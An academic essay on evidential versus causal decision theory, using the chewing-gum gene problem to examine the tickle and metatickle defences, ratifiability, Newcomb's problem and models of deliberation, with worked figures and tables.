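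An evidentialist can agree about chewing's effect on the throat and still hold that 80.9% and 48.5% are both accurate predictions, the first for people who choose to chew and the second for people who chew at random. An insurer who knew only that a customer had chosen to chew would be right to charge her for the higher risk. On the reasoning behind EDT, which Isaacs and Levinstein describe with some sympathy, an agent who wants to find out how well she would do by chewing should consider only the possibilities in which she chews, and in those the gene has probability P(gene | chew).

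Free and forced chewing provide different evidence, so the comparison does not show that EDT relies on a false belief. EDT and causal decision theory differ on whether that evidence should count in a choice. Still, the result is strange. A health minister who follows EDT should order the whole population to chew, because fewer people would die than under an order to abstain. Yet by the simple calculation, she should abstain when choosing for herself. *Did EDT get it right all along?* argues that verdicts of this kind are correct in medical cases.

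### The case for the evidential rule

EDT needs no notion of cause, and it also lets an agent divide up the possibilities however she likes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of choosing between £10 and a coin toss that pays £20 or nothing, where nobody will toss the coin if she takes the £10. Suitable states for this choice are hard to find, but she can easily list what each option might pay and how likely each payment is. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the book shows that a causal agent can also work directly with outcomes if she uses their probabilities on a subjunctive supposition.

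Ahmed argues, more philosophically, that a person's decisions are as open to outside influence as her digestion, and that only EDT fully accommodates this fact. The gum problem seems to suit this argument well, because the causal agent deletes the arrow from the gene to her choice even though she knows that the gene influences people's choices. She can reply that she deletes the arrow to work out what chewing would cause, that what made her chew doesn't matter for that purpose, and that she can do this without denying the gene's influence.

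### Managing the news

Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "managing the news" and "commends the ostrich as rational". The charge, as Gallow explains it in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, is that EDT favors acts that give good news about the world even when they make the world worse. Abstaining from gum is such an act. If all 5,000 chewers in the population abstained, 465 more of them would die.

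Isaacs and Levinstein report Ahmed's reply that a truly ostrich-like theory would recommend tampering directly with one's beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend this. An evidential agent gains nothing by forging a clean genetic test, since a test she has forged is no evidence about her genes.

A genuine test for the gene is more awkward for the theory. Once she knew the result, she would chew either way, because chewing would give her no further evidence about whether she has the gene. If people who take the test are no more likely than others to carry the gene, her risk if she takes it is 48.5%. Her risk if she refuses it and abstains is 19.8% on the simple calculation. So she would turn down a free test, and even pay to avoid one. The smoker in Jeffrey's version of Fisher's hypothesis has a similar conflict. Her credence that she will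 get cancer is 9.3% if she continues smoking and 2.5% if she quits, so she prefers to quit. But if she were certain which version of the gene she had, she would prefer to continue in either case.

Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which an evidential agent pays not to learn what is in the box. They find this only mildly embarrassing for EDT, since she is paying to stop herself from later making a choice she now thinks is worse. So they construct a case in which no later choice is at stake. John's captors have tossed a fair coin, and will free him on heads and torture him on tails. He goes through two rounds in a cell. In the first, a light flashes green with 90% probability if the coin landed heads, and red with 90% probability if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. His captors then erase his memory of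 the round. John is certain that he always decides the same way on seeing red, and he now sees red.

If he doesn't pay, his credence that he faces torture is 0.9. If he pays, the two lights are either red and red, which leaves his credence at 0.9, or green and red, which lowers it to 0.5. He can't tell which round he is in, so his credence in torture on the supposition that he pays is between 0.5 and 0.9. According to EDT, he should therefore pay, even though the coin has already landed and paying only makes the light less informative.

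The calculation depends on how people should form credences when they don't know where they are in a sequence of events, which is controversial. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that on one view, paying would not lower John's credence in torture at all. One can make the same complaint using the gum problem, which involves no erased memories. The complaint requires only that choosing gum be evidence of the gene for the agent, but many evidentialists doubt that this would be true of a self-aware agent.

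### Should you repair your own computer?

Vassend (2022) argues in *Sometimes it is Better to do Nothing* (*Ergo*) that some everyday decisions, without genes or predictors, depend on causal information that EDT can't represent, even in sophisticated forms that condition on common causes.

His example is a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairs and has no repair shop nearby. She believes that leaving the computer alone won't change its chance of working, and that any attempt to fix it will lower that chance. She can't put figures on the possible repairs, but these two beliefs are enough for her to decide to leave it alone.

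An evidential agent has trouble holding both beliefs. She would naturally express the first as P(works | leave it) = P(works) and the second as P(works | tamper) < P(works). But P(works) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to do each thing. If the computer freezes about once every three weeks, she might put its chance of getting through the next week at 2/3. Suppose tampering would cut that to 1/3, and she thinks there is a 10% chance she will tamper. The average is then 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63, which is lower than the 2/3 she started with.

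Vassend proves a general version of this result. He assumes only that some assignment of probabilities to an agent's acts would fit her other credences, not that she has credences about the acts themselves. The proof has a gap, because assigning a probability of 1 to leaving the computer alone fits those other credences and removes the contradiction. So the argument works only if the owner gives tampering some chance, as anyone still deciding presumably would.

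CDT has no such difficulty. In Vassend's model, the computer works when one part matches another, and normally the first part follows the second. Intervening to set the first part breaks that link, so the two then match only by luck. Leaving the computer alone is also an act, but it changes neither the causal graph nor the probabilities. The owner can therefore compare leaving it alone with each intervention.

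The simplest evidentialist answer is to give up the first belief and accept that leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it will work, from 0.63 to 0.67 in the example. The owner still leaves it alone. Vassend objects that the owner can then no longer match her overall credence to the computer's past record, and that she needs a view about what she will do before she can have one about whether the computer will work. These drawbacks seem minor. The record describes a computer that nobody was tampering with, so she can naturally use it for P(works | leave it). Her overall credence should be lower if she thinks she might tamper with the computer.

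Another answer is that EDT only tells agents to use conditional probabilities and lets them work those out by any method, including causal reasoning. Vassend replies that without some restriction, EDT would become the same as causal decision theory. An evidentialist could set P(cancer | smoking) equal to the probability of cancer after an intervention on smoking, and no smoking example would be a problem for her. He is right to ask for a restriction, and it applies to gum too. An evidentialist who wants to chew can't set P(gene | chew) at 0.5 merely because gum doesn't alter genes. She has to identify something the agent already knows that makes chewing uninformative about the gene.

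## Would an evidential agent who knows her own desires chew gum?

The agent may already know whether she craves gum. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), the philosopher Ellery Eells based a defence of EDT on this kind of knowledge. He wanted an evidential theory that would recommend the same choice as dominance reasoning and CDT in cases like this one, and he thought it would do so for an agent who knew her own desires.

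Philosophers call this the tickle defence. The name comes from a thought experiment, retold by Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, about a chooser in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in his left little finger just when the million is in the box. Once he has noticed whether his finger tickles, his choice tells him nothing more about the box. A craving for gum might do the same for the gene. The argument runs:

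1. The gene makes people chew only by giving them certain desires and beliefs.
2. The agent knows what her desires and beliefs are.
3. So, given what she knows, chewing tells her nothing more about whether she carries the gene.
4. Gum lowers her risk whether or not she carries the gene, so EDT recommends chewing.

Eells stated the claim about how the gene works as an assumption. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) quotes the passage, in which Eells supposes that a common cause leads a rational person to act by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that she believes this herself.

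### The craving and the figures

Let T stand for everything the agent knows about her own desires and beliefs. T screens off chewing from the gene if, once she knows T, learning that she will chew would tell her nothing more about whether she carries it:

P(gene | chew, T) = P(gene | abstain, T) = P(gene | T)

Khan derives this condition from Eells's assumption. If the gene influences chewing only through desires and beliefs, then among people with the same desires and beliefs, carriers are no more likely to chew than anyone else:

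P(chew | gene, T) = P(chew | no gene, T)

This kind of independence is symmetric, so if carrying the gene makes no difference to the probability of chewing, then chewing makes no difference to the probability of carrying the gene.

To apply this to the gum population, we need to know how common the craving is. Suppose that 99% of carriers crave gum, compared with 11% of non-carriers, that ten out of every eleven people with the craving chew, whichever gene they have, and that nobody else does. The numbers of chewers and abstainers are then the same as before:

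| | Chew | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers with the craving | 4,500 | 450 |
| Non-carriers with the craving | 500 | 50 |
| Carriers without the craving | 0 | 50 |
| Non-carriers without the craving | 0 | 4,450 |

Of the 5,500 people with the craving, 4,950 (90%) carry the gene. The share is the same among the 5,000 of them who chew and the 500 who abstain. So an agent who notices a craving should have a credence of 0.9 that she carries the gene, whichever option she considers. Her risk of death is 80.9% if she chews and 90.2% if she abstains. Only 50 of the 4,500 people without the craving carry the gene, so an agent who finds no craving has a risk of 8.9% if she chews and 12% if she abstains. EDT recommends chewing in both cases.

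(Nobody without the craving chewed in this population, so the frequencies alone don't show what chewing would reveal about such a person. The assumption that the gene works only through the craving fills that gap.)

The craving is bad news, but the agent has it whether or not she chews. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a gene that makes people like grapes and also makes them burst into flames. Someone who finds that he wants grapes may as well eat them, because he has already learned about the gene from wanting them.

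Khan extends the derivation to conclude that the act tells the agent nothing about the outcome either. That is true of smoking in the lesion problem, but not of gum. Eells's original defence assumed a conjunctive fork, in which a common cause has two effects that are independent once we hold the cause fixed. Gum and abscesses don't fit this pattern. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, later defended EDT without that assumption. They hold that the theory's presuppositions are about rational deliberation, not the nature of causality. For gum, the defence needs only the condition about chewing and the gene.

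### Cravings that are hard to read

*Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells's later claim that EDT gives correct advice to a decision maker who "monitors" the relevant aspects of her deliberation. How well must she monitor them? *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* finds it plausible that a gene for smoking would produce a strong urge, and that people can tell whether they have such an urge. But they may be worse at telling how strong an urge is, or where it comes from.

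Suppose the agent feels a craving, which puts her credence in the gene at 0.9, but can't judge its strength. Carriers tend to have stronger cravings, so even among people who would describe the feeling as she does, carriers chew slightly more often than non-carriers. If 95% of these carriers and 90% of these non-carriers chew, her credence in the gene is 0.905 if she chews and 0.818 if she abstains. Her risk of death is 81.3% if she chews and 83% if she abstains, so she chews. But if only 85% of the non-carriers chew, the credences become 0.910 and 0.75, and the risks 81.7% and 77%, so under EDT she should abstain.

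So the defence can still work with some uncertainty about the craving, because gum lowers a carrier's risk by ten percentage points. It allows less uncertainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the lesion problem, where the agent values smoking only a thousandth as much as avoiding cancer. If smoking raises her credence in cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point after she has accounted for every urge she can detect, then under EDT she should not smoke.

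The agent might also be unable to detect the desire, in which case the simple calculation applies again and she abstains. According to Yudkowsky, Eells answered that the agent's tentative decision could serve as evidence in place of a felt urge.

EDT has an awkward consequence for an agent who could examine her feelings but has not yet done so. After examining them, she would chew gum whatever she found, so EDT implies that she should avoid introspection, just as it implied that she should refuse a free genetic test. A defender can reply that people usually notice a craving without deciding to look for one. This reply is fair for strong cravings but weaker for the faint ones that cause the problem.

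Even complete knowledge of her desires might not be enough, because people don't always do what they have decided to do. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* describes an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which two prisoners each choose whether to rat on the other. Each believes that either of them might slip, by choosing to rat and then failing to, or the reverse. Each also believes that their tendencies to slip are correlated, though neither prisoner influences the other. Beliefs and desires don't explain the slips, so no amount of self-knowledge will remove the correlation. A gene could work like this if it made carriers absent-mindedly put gum in their mouths after deciding not to. Perhaps the evidentialist should answer that the agent is choosing what to decide, and that deciding to chew is no evidence of a tendency to slip. This seems to deal with the gum case,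 but it requires EDT to rank decisions, whereas Jeffrey's formula ranks acts.

### An experiment with cold water

People sometimes act to get good news without noticing it. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people would choose actions that were signs of a good outcome but did not cause it. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water, once before exercise and once after. According to *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought the research was about the psychological and medical aspects of athletics, and believed that how long they could keep an arm in the water was a sign of their health. Some students heard that exercise raises tolerance of the cold in people with healthy hearts, and others heard that exercise lowers it. None of them had reason to think that cold water would improve their heart.

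After the exercise, most of the students changed their times in the direction they had heard was healthy, and most denied having tried to. Those who denied it were more likely than the few who admitted it to conclude that they had a healthy heart.

This counts against the assumption that people know why they act as they do. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how to describe such behavior. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) contrasts the view that self-deception is only biased judgment with the view that one part of a person really deceives another. On either view, the tickle defence is in trouble if the agent doesn't notice what is influencing her choice. But the gum-chewer has to notice a wish for gum, and people may well be better at noticing that sort of wish than the wish to look healthy that the students missed.

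The students who admitted trying give Eells's argument more support. They knew why they had kept their arms in the water as long as they did, and were less inclined to treat their times as a sign of anything. The same should be true of someone who abstains from gum to get the good news that goes with abstaining. If she realizes that this is her reason, her abstaining shows that she has read the studies and fears the gene, which could be true of carriers and non-carriers alike.

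### Advice for people who don't know themselves

Lewis accepted in 1981 that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected that decision theory shouldn't be only for such agents. We should also be able to use it to work out what it would be rational for a partly rational person to do, and whether her methods will lead her to do it.

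An agent who has no idea whether she craves gum should still chew according to CDT, but should abstain according to EDT. Yet she can work out that an evidential adviser who knew whether she craved gum would tell her to chew either way. By abstaining, she would act against advice that she knows any adviser with better information about her desires would give.

An evidentialist could accept this result and argue that advice should fit the information a person has. She could also say that the agent ought to find out more about herself before choosing, but this doesn't help an agent who can't, and by EDT's own calculation the agent would prefer not to find out. Neither answer seems very satisfying. CDT gives the right verdict for all gum-chewers, while the tickle defence gives it only for those who are self-aware.

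Huttegger lists Lewis among several critics of the defence's assumptions. However, he thinks the defence's most obvious gap is that Eells does not make clear whether the agent needs to know the beliefs and desires she starts with or the ones she arrives at by deliberating, or how she comes to know them.

### If everyone who read the study chewed

Yudkowsky raises a different doubt, about whether the correlation could persist once people knew about it. Suppose everybody is either a causal agent or an evidential agent who reasons by the tickle defence. Once they read the second study, they will all chew, whether or not they carry the gene. Chewing will then no longer be evidence of the gene, even to an outside observer. The worried friend should think a reader who chews has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, the same as anyone else. If only some people have read the study, chewing and the gene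 may still be correlated in the population as a whole, but not among the readers.

The argument mirrors the earlier one about evidential agents who all abstain, and it has the same gap. If every reader chews, there are no frequencies from which to estimate how likely a reader who abstained would be to carry the gene. If an evidential reader's credence in the gene is 0.5 given that she chews, her risk from chewing is 48.5%, so she should chew only if her credence in the gene given that she abstains is above about 0.43. A credence that high would be reasonable if she thinks a reader would abstain only through some random lapse, but not if she thinks abstaining readers would mostly be people with no taste for gum, since few of those carry the gene. To rule out the latter, she has to take her own taste for gum into account, which brings her back to the tickle defence. The argument is also somewhat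 circular when applied to evidential agents, because it begins by assuming that they will chew.

Still, Yudkowsky has shown that the problem needs a more detailed story than it usually gets, and he supplies one. He imagines a world in which most people are evidential agents by instinct and don't take their own desires into account. About 50,000 years ago, the first statisticians drew tables of medical outcomes on cave walls, and people began to avoid gum to convince themselves that they did not carry the gene. This harmed the carriers, who needed gum most. Then a mutation spread that turned carriers, and only carriers, into a different kind of decision-maker, who chews. In this world, chewing is evidence of the gene, and remains so no matter how many people know the statistics.

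The evidential agents in this story could discover their mistake. Each of them lacks the gene, so her risk is 8% if she chews and 11% if she abstains, but she expects that if she chews, her risk will match the much higher death rate of people who chew. Yudkowsky supposes that abscesses are unpleasant but not fatal and that everyone has a fresh chance of getting one each day. If one of these agents chewed gum for a few months, she would get fewer abscesses than she had predicted. She could also have found the mistake without chewing gum, by reflecting that people who reason as she does don't carry the gene.

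Yudkowsky also considers the choice from the perspective of a carrier, whom he calls Louie. If Louie and everyone who reasons like him avoided gum, the whole population would avoid it. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign of good genes, and more carriers would get abscesses. This reasoning comes from Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if everyone using the same decision method reached the same conclusion.

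### A gene for a way of deciding

Yudkowsky's invented gene works by changing how its carriers make decisions, so it need not cause a craving. If a gene could do this, two people with the same beliefs and desires might still differ in whether they chew, and that difference would be evidence about their genes.

Eells thought this could not happen to rational people. He held that a common cause may affect a rational person's beliefs and desires but not her decision rule, because whatever made her rational, such as her training, will influence that rule much more strongly. Radford Neal (2026) replies in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that this works only if nobody involved is mistaken about which decision rule is correct. Trying to be rational doesn't rule out such mistakes. Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years, and whichever side is right, many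 careful people on the other side have been wrong for decades.

Ahmed, who accepts the tickle defence, gives a better argument in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). A lesion that makes people smoke will do so even if they have never heard of it. Such people don't think of smoking as evidence of a lesion, so EDT and CDT recommend the same choice to them, and a preference for one theory can't explain why they smoke. The lesion must therefore work in some other way, which Ahmed takes to be through their desires and beliefs. The argument fits the chewing-gum problem well. The people in Yudkowsky's two studies had picked up their habits before anyone knew about CGTA, so they can hardly have been chewing because they favored CDT.

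Neal thinks this reasoning is correct for the version of the problem Ahmed has in mind, but constructs another. In it, everybody long ago believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but did not cause it. Everybody also wanted to smoke, though less than they wanted to avoid cancer. Some smoked and some didn't. Later research confirmed the correlation, and a trial that forced randomly chosen people to smoke showed that smoking doesn't cause cancer. Interviews find no difference between smokers and non-smokers in what they believe or desire. Everyone now knows all of this. The only explanation left seems to be that a lesion affects both the risk of cancer and the rule by which people decide.

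Here the agent feels no urge that would give her advance warning, so her decision to smoke should make her expect cancer. Neal concludes that EDT seems to advise against smoking while CDT advises smoking, and he sides with CDT. He compares the case to noticing that people you consider rational get cancer more often than people you consider irrational. It would be odd to try to avoid cancer by doing something you thought irrational. He concedes one difference from the ordinary lesion problem, where smokers can tell non-smokers that they gave up a pleasure for nothing and could have done better. In the new version, non-smokers without the lesion tend to lack the smokers' way of reasoning, so they could have done better only with unusual effort.

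An evidentialist can reply to Neal that an agent may also know her own decision rule. Suppose that 90% of people with the gum gene are causal agents and 90% of those without it are evidential agents. Before she decides, someone who is sure she is an evidential agent should then have a credence of 0.1 that she has the gene. If chewing doesn't change that credence, her risk is 16.1% if she chews and 19.8% if she abstains, so she should chew. But if all evidential agents reason this way, they will all chew, and the correlation Neal needs will disappear.

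His story therefore depends on people not knowing which rule they follow, or not using that knowledge. He allows for this by saying that people may follow their rule unconsciously, and that they all think of themselves as rational. These are agents of the kind Lewis had in mind, with incomplete knowledge of how they reason rather than of what they want. Ahmed can't easily dismiss such agents because, as Neal points out, he himself argues in discussing the Prisoner's Dilemma that a common cause might undermine the tickle defence by affecting how people deliberate.

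### Is it still the same problem?

In Ahmed's version of the smoking lesion problem, the smoker is called Susan, and Ahmed thinks it clear that she should smoke. Neal believes that everyone agrees. (*Did EDT get it right all along?* is an exception.)

If the tickle defence works for Susan, she should smoke according to both EDT and CDT. Ahmed concludes, and Neal agrees, that someone who can sense whether she has the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion case, meaning one that could help to show which theory is correct. The same goes for a gum-chewer who notices her craving. Her choice is neither a counterexample to EDT nor support for EDT over CDT. Anyone who wants to use the gum case as a counterexample to EDT has to describe an agent for whom chewing is still evidence of the gene after she has consulted her own feelings.

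The usual descriptions of the problem don't specify whether the agent knows her own desires. In a discussion titled *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, one participant asks whether people could simply check if they enjoy smoking. Another answers that they can in only some versions of the problem, and that there seems to be no agreement about what the scenario is. Yudkowsky's gum story also leaves this open, since it specifies that carriers tend to chew but not what being a carrier feels like.

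Neal also suspects that the tickle defence is "perhaps too clever". He doubts that people think Susan should smoke because they have reasoned about what her urges reveal. They may just have noticed that smoking doesn't cause cancer in the story, and evidentialists may have looked afterwards for a way to reach the same answer without mentioning causes. An evidentialist can fairly reply that her theory is about which choice is rational, not how people form their opinions. But we can test Neal's suspicion by making the urge undetectable and changing nothing else. EDT's advice to Susan then changes from smoking to not smoking. Few people who thought she should smoke would change their minds on learning that she can't feel the urge, which suggests that the urge was never their reason.

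## Can an agent learn what she needs from her own tentative decision?

Even an agent who can't detect a craving for gum can notice which way she is leaning. In place of a felt urge, Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, relied on what philosophers call a metatickle, which is an agent's knowledge of her own beliefs, desires and tentative decision. Anyone who deliberates has some knowledge of this kind, whatever she feels. Howard Sobel describes how she would use it in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*:

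1. Calculate the evidential expected utility of each option.
2. Tentatively decide on the better one.
3. Treat that tentative decision as evidence, and recalculate.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose the gum-chewer starts from the population's figures, which put her risk of death at 80.9% if she chews and 19.8% if she abstains. She tentatively decides to abstain. That decision is evidence that she lacks the gene, and it lowers her credence that she has it to 0.1. Suppose also that once she has taken the decision into account, acting would give her no further evidence about the gene. Her credence is then 0.1 whichever option she considers, which makes chewing the better option, so she changes her mind. Her new decision is evidence that she has the gene, but chewing is still better.

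| Tentative decision | Credence in the gene | Risk if she chews | Risk if she abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.9 if she chews, 0.1 if she abstains | 80.9% | 19.8% |
| Abstain | 0.1 | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Chew | 0.9 | 80.9% | 90.2% |

The procedure stops there, and EDT has told her to chew.

By her original calculation, deliberating looks like a terrible choice, since it has raised her risk from 19.8% to 80.9%. She would apparently prefer not to deliberate, just as she would refuse a free genetic test. Her defenders need a plausible principle that EDT doesn't include, namely that a rational choice rests on everything the agent could learn by thinking. Huttegger finds such a principle in Joyce's work, and quotes Jeffrey's similar view that the credences that matter are those an agent has when she finishes deliberating.

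The figures of 0.1 and 0.9 are also doubtful, because she reached her first tentative decision by arithmetic, which comes out the same for carriers and non-carriers. Perhaps, then, neither tentative decision should move her credence from 0.5. The answer doesn't change if so, because chewing is better at any single credence. What the procedure can't do without is the assumption that the final act adds no evidence. If *D* is her tentative decision, she needs

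P(gene | chew, D) = P(gene | abstain, D)

### Broken resolutions

This condition lets the gene influence what she decides, but not whether she carries out her decision. It doesn't have to hold exactly. If her credence in the gene is 0.1 given that she decides to abstain and does, the procedure will still lead her to chew as long as her credence is no higher than about 0.146 given that she decides to abstain but chews anyway.

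A gene that gives people a taste for gum might easily break the condition by more than that. Suppose that among people who decide to abstain, 10% of carriers chew anyway, compared with 2% of non-carriers. Once the agent has tentatively decided to abstain, her credence that she has the gene is 0.36 if she chews and 0.09 if she abstains. Her risk is then 36.9% if she chews and 19.1% if she abstains, so she sticks to her decision. The procedure stops after one round with the answer that she should abstain, which Eells wanted to avoid.

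Ranking decisions instead of acts doesn't help here, because a decision to chew is itself evidence of the gene. She would need some earlier state of mind to screen off that evidence, and the same question would arise about the step from that state to the decision.

### Ratifiable options

Jeffrey proposed a test that does the work of the procedure in one step. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), as *Metatickles and Ratificationism* reports, he called an option ratifiable if it is at least as desirable as every alternative on the hypothesis that the agent finally chooses it. If *a*\* is the decision to do *a*, then *a* is ratifiable when, for every alternative *b*,

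des(a | a\*) ≥ des(b | a\*)

Jeffrey's slogan was to choose "for the person you expect to be when you have chosen".

If the final act adds no evidence, the bottom two rows of the table give the result for gum. If the agent supposes she has decided to abstain, chewing is safer (16.1% against 19.8%), so abstaining is not ratifiable. If she supposes she has decided to chew, chewing is again safer (80.9% against 90.2%), so chewing is ratifiable. She only has to imagine having made each decision, without working through a series of changes of mind. Sobel suggests that Jeffrey may have liked the test partly because less sophisticated agents could use it.

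Jeffrey's own illustration was a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each get four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Each thinks the other will probably do as he does, so under simple EDT he should stay silent. But once he supposes that he has decided on silence, he is nearly sure that the other prisoner will be silent too, and he would go free by confessing, so silence is not ratifiable. Confessing is ratifiable, because a prisoner who has decided to confess expects the other to confess too, and so expects four years if he confesses and ten if he doesn't.

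Jeffrey defended ratifiability in 1981, but van Fraassen's variant led him to give it up as a general solution by the time he finished the 1983 edition. In the variant, the prisoners' slips, where they act against their own decisions, are correlated. Even a prisoner who has decided on silence should therefore expect four years if he confesses, because the other would probably slip too, and one year if he stays silent. This makes silence ratifiable and confessing unratifiable, although Jeffrey was sure that confessing was still right. Sobel finds the variant hard to believe, because people act against a final decision through accidents such as a stroke or a secret dose of a truth drug, and these would have to happen to both prisoners together. That seems right about prisoners, but a gene that weakens resolutions not to chew gum is less far-fetched.

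Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines ratifiability in a way that avoids the trouble with slips. An act is ratifiable if, given the probabilities the agent would have on learning that she had taken it, no alternative has a higher *causal* expected utility. Abstaining from gum is then not ratifiable, even if carriers are bad at keeping resolutions, because the agent assesses chewing with the credence of 0.1 that goes with abstaining and ignores any further evidence that chewing would provide. But she has to know which states lie outside her influence, and Skyrms points out that an agent who knows this can find the right act more simply by using CDT.

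Others doubt that ratifiability should guide choice at all. Schwarz notes that rules requiring a ratifiable option often give no recommendation in the cases they are meant for, because no option is ratifiable. Wlodek Rabinowicz once thought that an option's stability gave an agent some reason to take it, but later concluded that it gave her none.

### The popcorn problem

Sobel's main objection doesn't depend on slips. Suppose you want popcorn but are nearly sure that the cinema has sold out. You also believe that whenever there is popcorn, a signal flashes on the screen too fast for you to notice, and that you will go to the lobby only if the signal prompts you to. If there is popcorn, going is worth 10 and staying is worth −2. If there is none, going is worth −10 and staying is worth 0. If you follow CDT and your credence in popcorn is 0.02, you will value going at −9.6 and stay in your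 seat. But if you follow EDT and your credence in popcorn is 0.95 on the supposition that you go, you will value going at 9. You will then lean towards going, which will make you more confident that there is popcorn, which will make going look better still. The procedure settles on going to the lobby, even though there is almost certainly no popcorn.

An evidentialist might object that arithmetic, rather than the signal, made you lean towards going, so your leaning is no sign of popcorn. Sobel has a version of the case that answers this objection, in which the manager predicts very reliably who will come and stocks popcorn accordingly.

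The gum problem differs from Sobel's because chewing is better whether or not the agent has the gene, whereas going to the lobby is better only if there is popcorn. But the two problems become more alike if the agent dislikes gum enough to accept five extra percentage points of risk to avoid it. After tentatively deciding to abstain, she compares 21.1 for chewing (the 16.1% risk plus five points for the unpleasantness) with 19.8 for abstaining, and abstains. Had she tentatively decided to chew, she would have compared 85.9 for chewing with 90.2 for abstaining, and chewed. Both options are ratifiable, so the ratifiability test doesn't settle which to take, and the procedure stops at whichever she considers first. If she starts from the population's figures, she considers abstaining first. A causal agent with the same dislike and a credence of 0.5 in the gene compares 53.5 for chewing with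 55 for abstaining, and chews. So EDT and CDT can disagree even when the agent's tentative decision gives her all the evidence her act could.

*Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) accepts that ideal agents who attend to their metatickles might plausibly never face a Newcomb problem on which the two theories disagree, but argues that the theories still disagree on some problems without a dominant option. It adds that evidential and causal agents would hope for different things in some cases where someone else chooses. The gum-chewer's friend, for example, has no tentative decision of her own to learn from, so on evidential principles she should hope to hear that the agent will abstain, even though gum would protect the agent.

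### Why the procedure ends with both boxes

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the dominant option, and the procedure works as it does for gum. Suppose the agent's credence that the million is there is 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. Under simple EDT, one box is worth $900,000 and both are worth $101,000, so she tentatively decides on one box. She is now 90% confident of the million. If her final act gives her no further evidence, one box is still worth $900,000 but both are now worth $901,000, so she switches to both. Her credence in the million drops to 0.1, but taking both is still worth $1,000 more, so she keeps that decision.

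She has reached the causal agent's answer without mentioning causes. But Eells's argument won't help evidentialists who want to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the assumption that lets them chew gum also leads them to take both boxes and miss out on the million.

An agent who could foresee the outcome of her deliberation would have nothing to deliberate about. Skyrms proves that if an agent knows she will finish deliberating by choosing whatever maximizes causal expected utility, and knows how she will break ties, she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable option. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable on this definition. Her credence that she will take one box is therefore zero from the start, and her probabilities given that act are undefined, so simple EDT cannot calculate a value for one-boxing and cannot recommend it. This removes the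 conflict between EDT and CDT, but only by making the agent sure that she will follow CDT, which an evidential agent has no right to assume about herself.

### Getting stuck

In the procedure described so far, the agent jumps from a firm leaning one way to a firm leaning the other. In 1982 Skyrms published a model in which an agent changes her mind gradually, and found that she may never finish doing so. Huttegger explains the model in terms of the agent's credence, while deliberating, that she will take a given option, here called her act credence. It shifts continuously towards whichever option currently has the higher evidential expected utility. The evidence her act would provide is greatest when she is undecided and shrinks to nothing as she becomes certain what she will do.

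To see how this affects the gum-chewer, let *c* be her act credence for chewing. Suppose that chewing would raise her credence in the gene by 3.2*c*(1 − *c*) compared with abstaining. The gap is then 0.8, the same as in the population, when she is evenly divided, and zero when she is certain either way. Suppose also that as she leans towards one option, her credence in the gene given that option keeps its population value, while her credence in the gene given the other option moves towards that value.

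If she starts evenly divided, she prefers to abstain, so *c* falls. As it falls, chewing becomes less informative. When *c* reaches about 0.014, chewing would raise her credence in the gene only from 0.1 to 0.146, and the two options are equally good. If *c* fell any further, chewing would look better and *c* would rise again. So she stays there, 98.6% sure that she will abstain but unable to reach a firm decision. She reaches a firm decision to chew only if she begins more than about 96.6% sure that she will chew.

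In Newcomb's problem, with the same formula for the gap, her probability of taking both boxes gets stuck at about 1 in 3,200. Skyrms described such an agent as almost sure she will take one box, but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

Eells responded with a model in which agents also feel some urgency about reaching a decision. The longer they deliberate, the more they avoid indecision, and he argued that this would lead them to take both boxes. Huttegger objects that EDT works with credences and utilities, and urgency is neither, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. He also finds it unclear why urgency should push the agent towards two boxes rather than one. An agent who is 98.6% sure that she will abstain from gum, and must decide now, would presumably abstain.

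### Letting the evidence fade

Huttegger's solution is to let the agent keep deliberating when her options are tied. In Skyrms's model, the act loses its evidential value only as she becomes certain what she will do. In Huttegger's, it loses that value as she learns more about her attitudes, even if she remains undecided. He assumes that her credences in the state given each act move towards each other throughout deliberation and stay equal once they meet. He keeps Skyrms's rule that her act credence moves towards whichever option currently looks better.

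For the gum-chewer, suppose that each stage of thinking halves the gap between the two credences:

| Credence in the gene if she chews | Credence if she abstains | Risk if she chews | Risk if she abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 80.9% | 19.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 64.7% | 37.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 56.6% | 46.2% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 52.6% | 50.6% |
| 0.525 | 0.475 | 50.5% | 52.8% |

At first she moves towards abstaining. Once the gap is below about 7.7 percentage points, she reverses direction and becomes steadily more confident that she will chew. In Newcomb's problem, the extra $1,000 is so small compared with the million that the gap has to fall below a tenth of a percentage point, which takes ten halvings instead of four. Her deliberation still ends with the causal answer. Huttegger shows that this happens from practically any starting point and for a wide class of rules, however fast the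 two credences converge.

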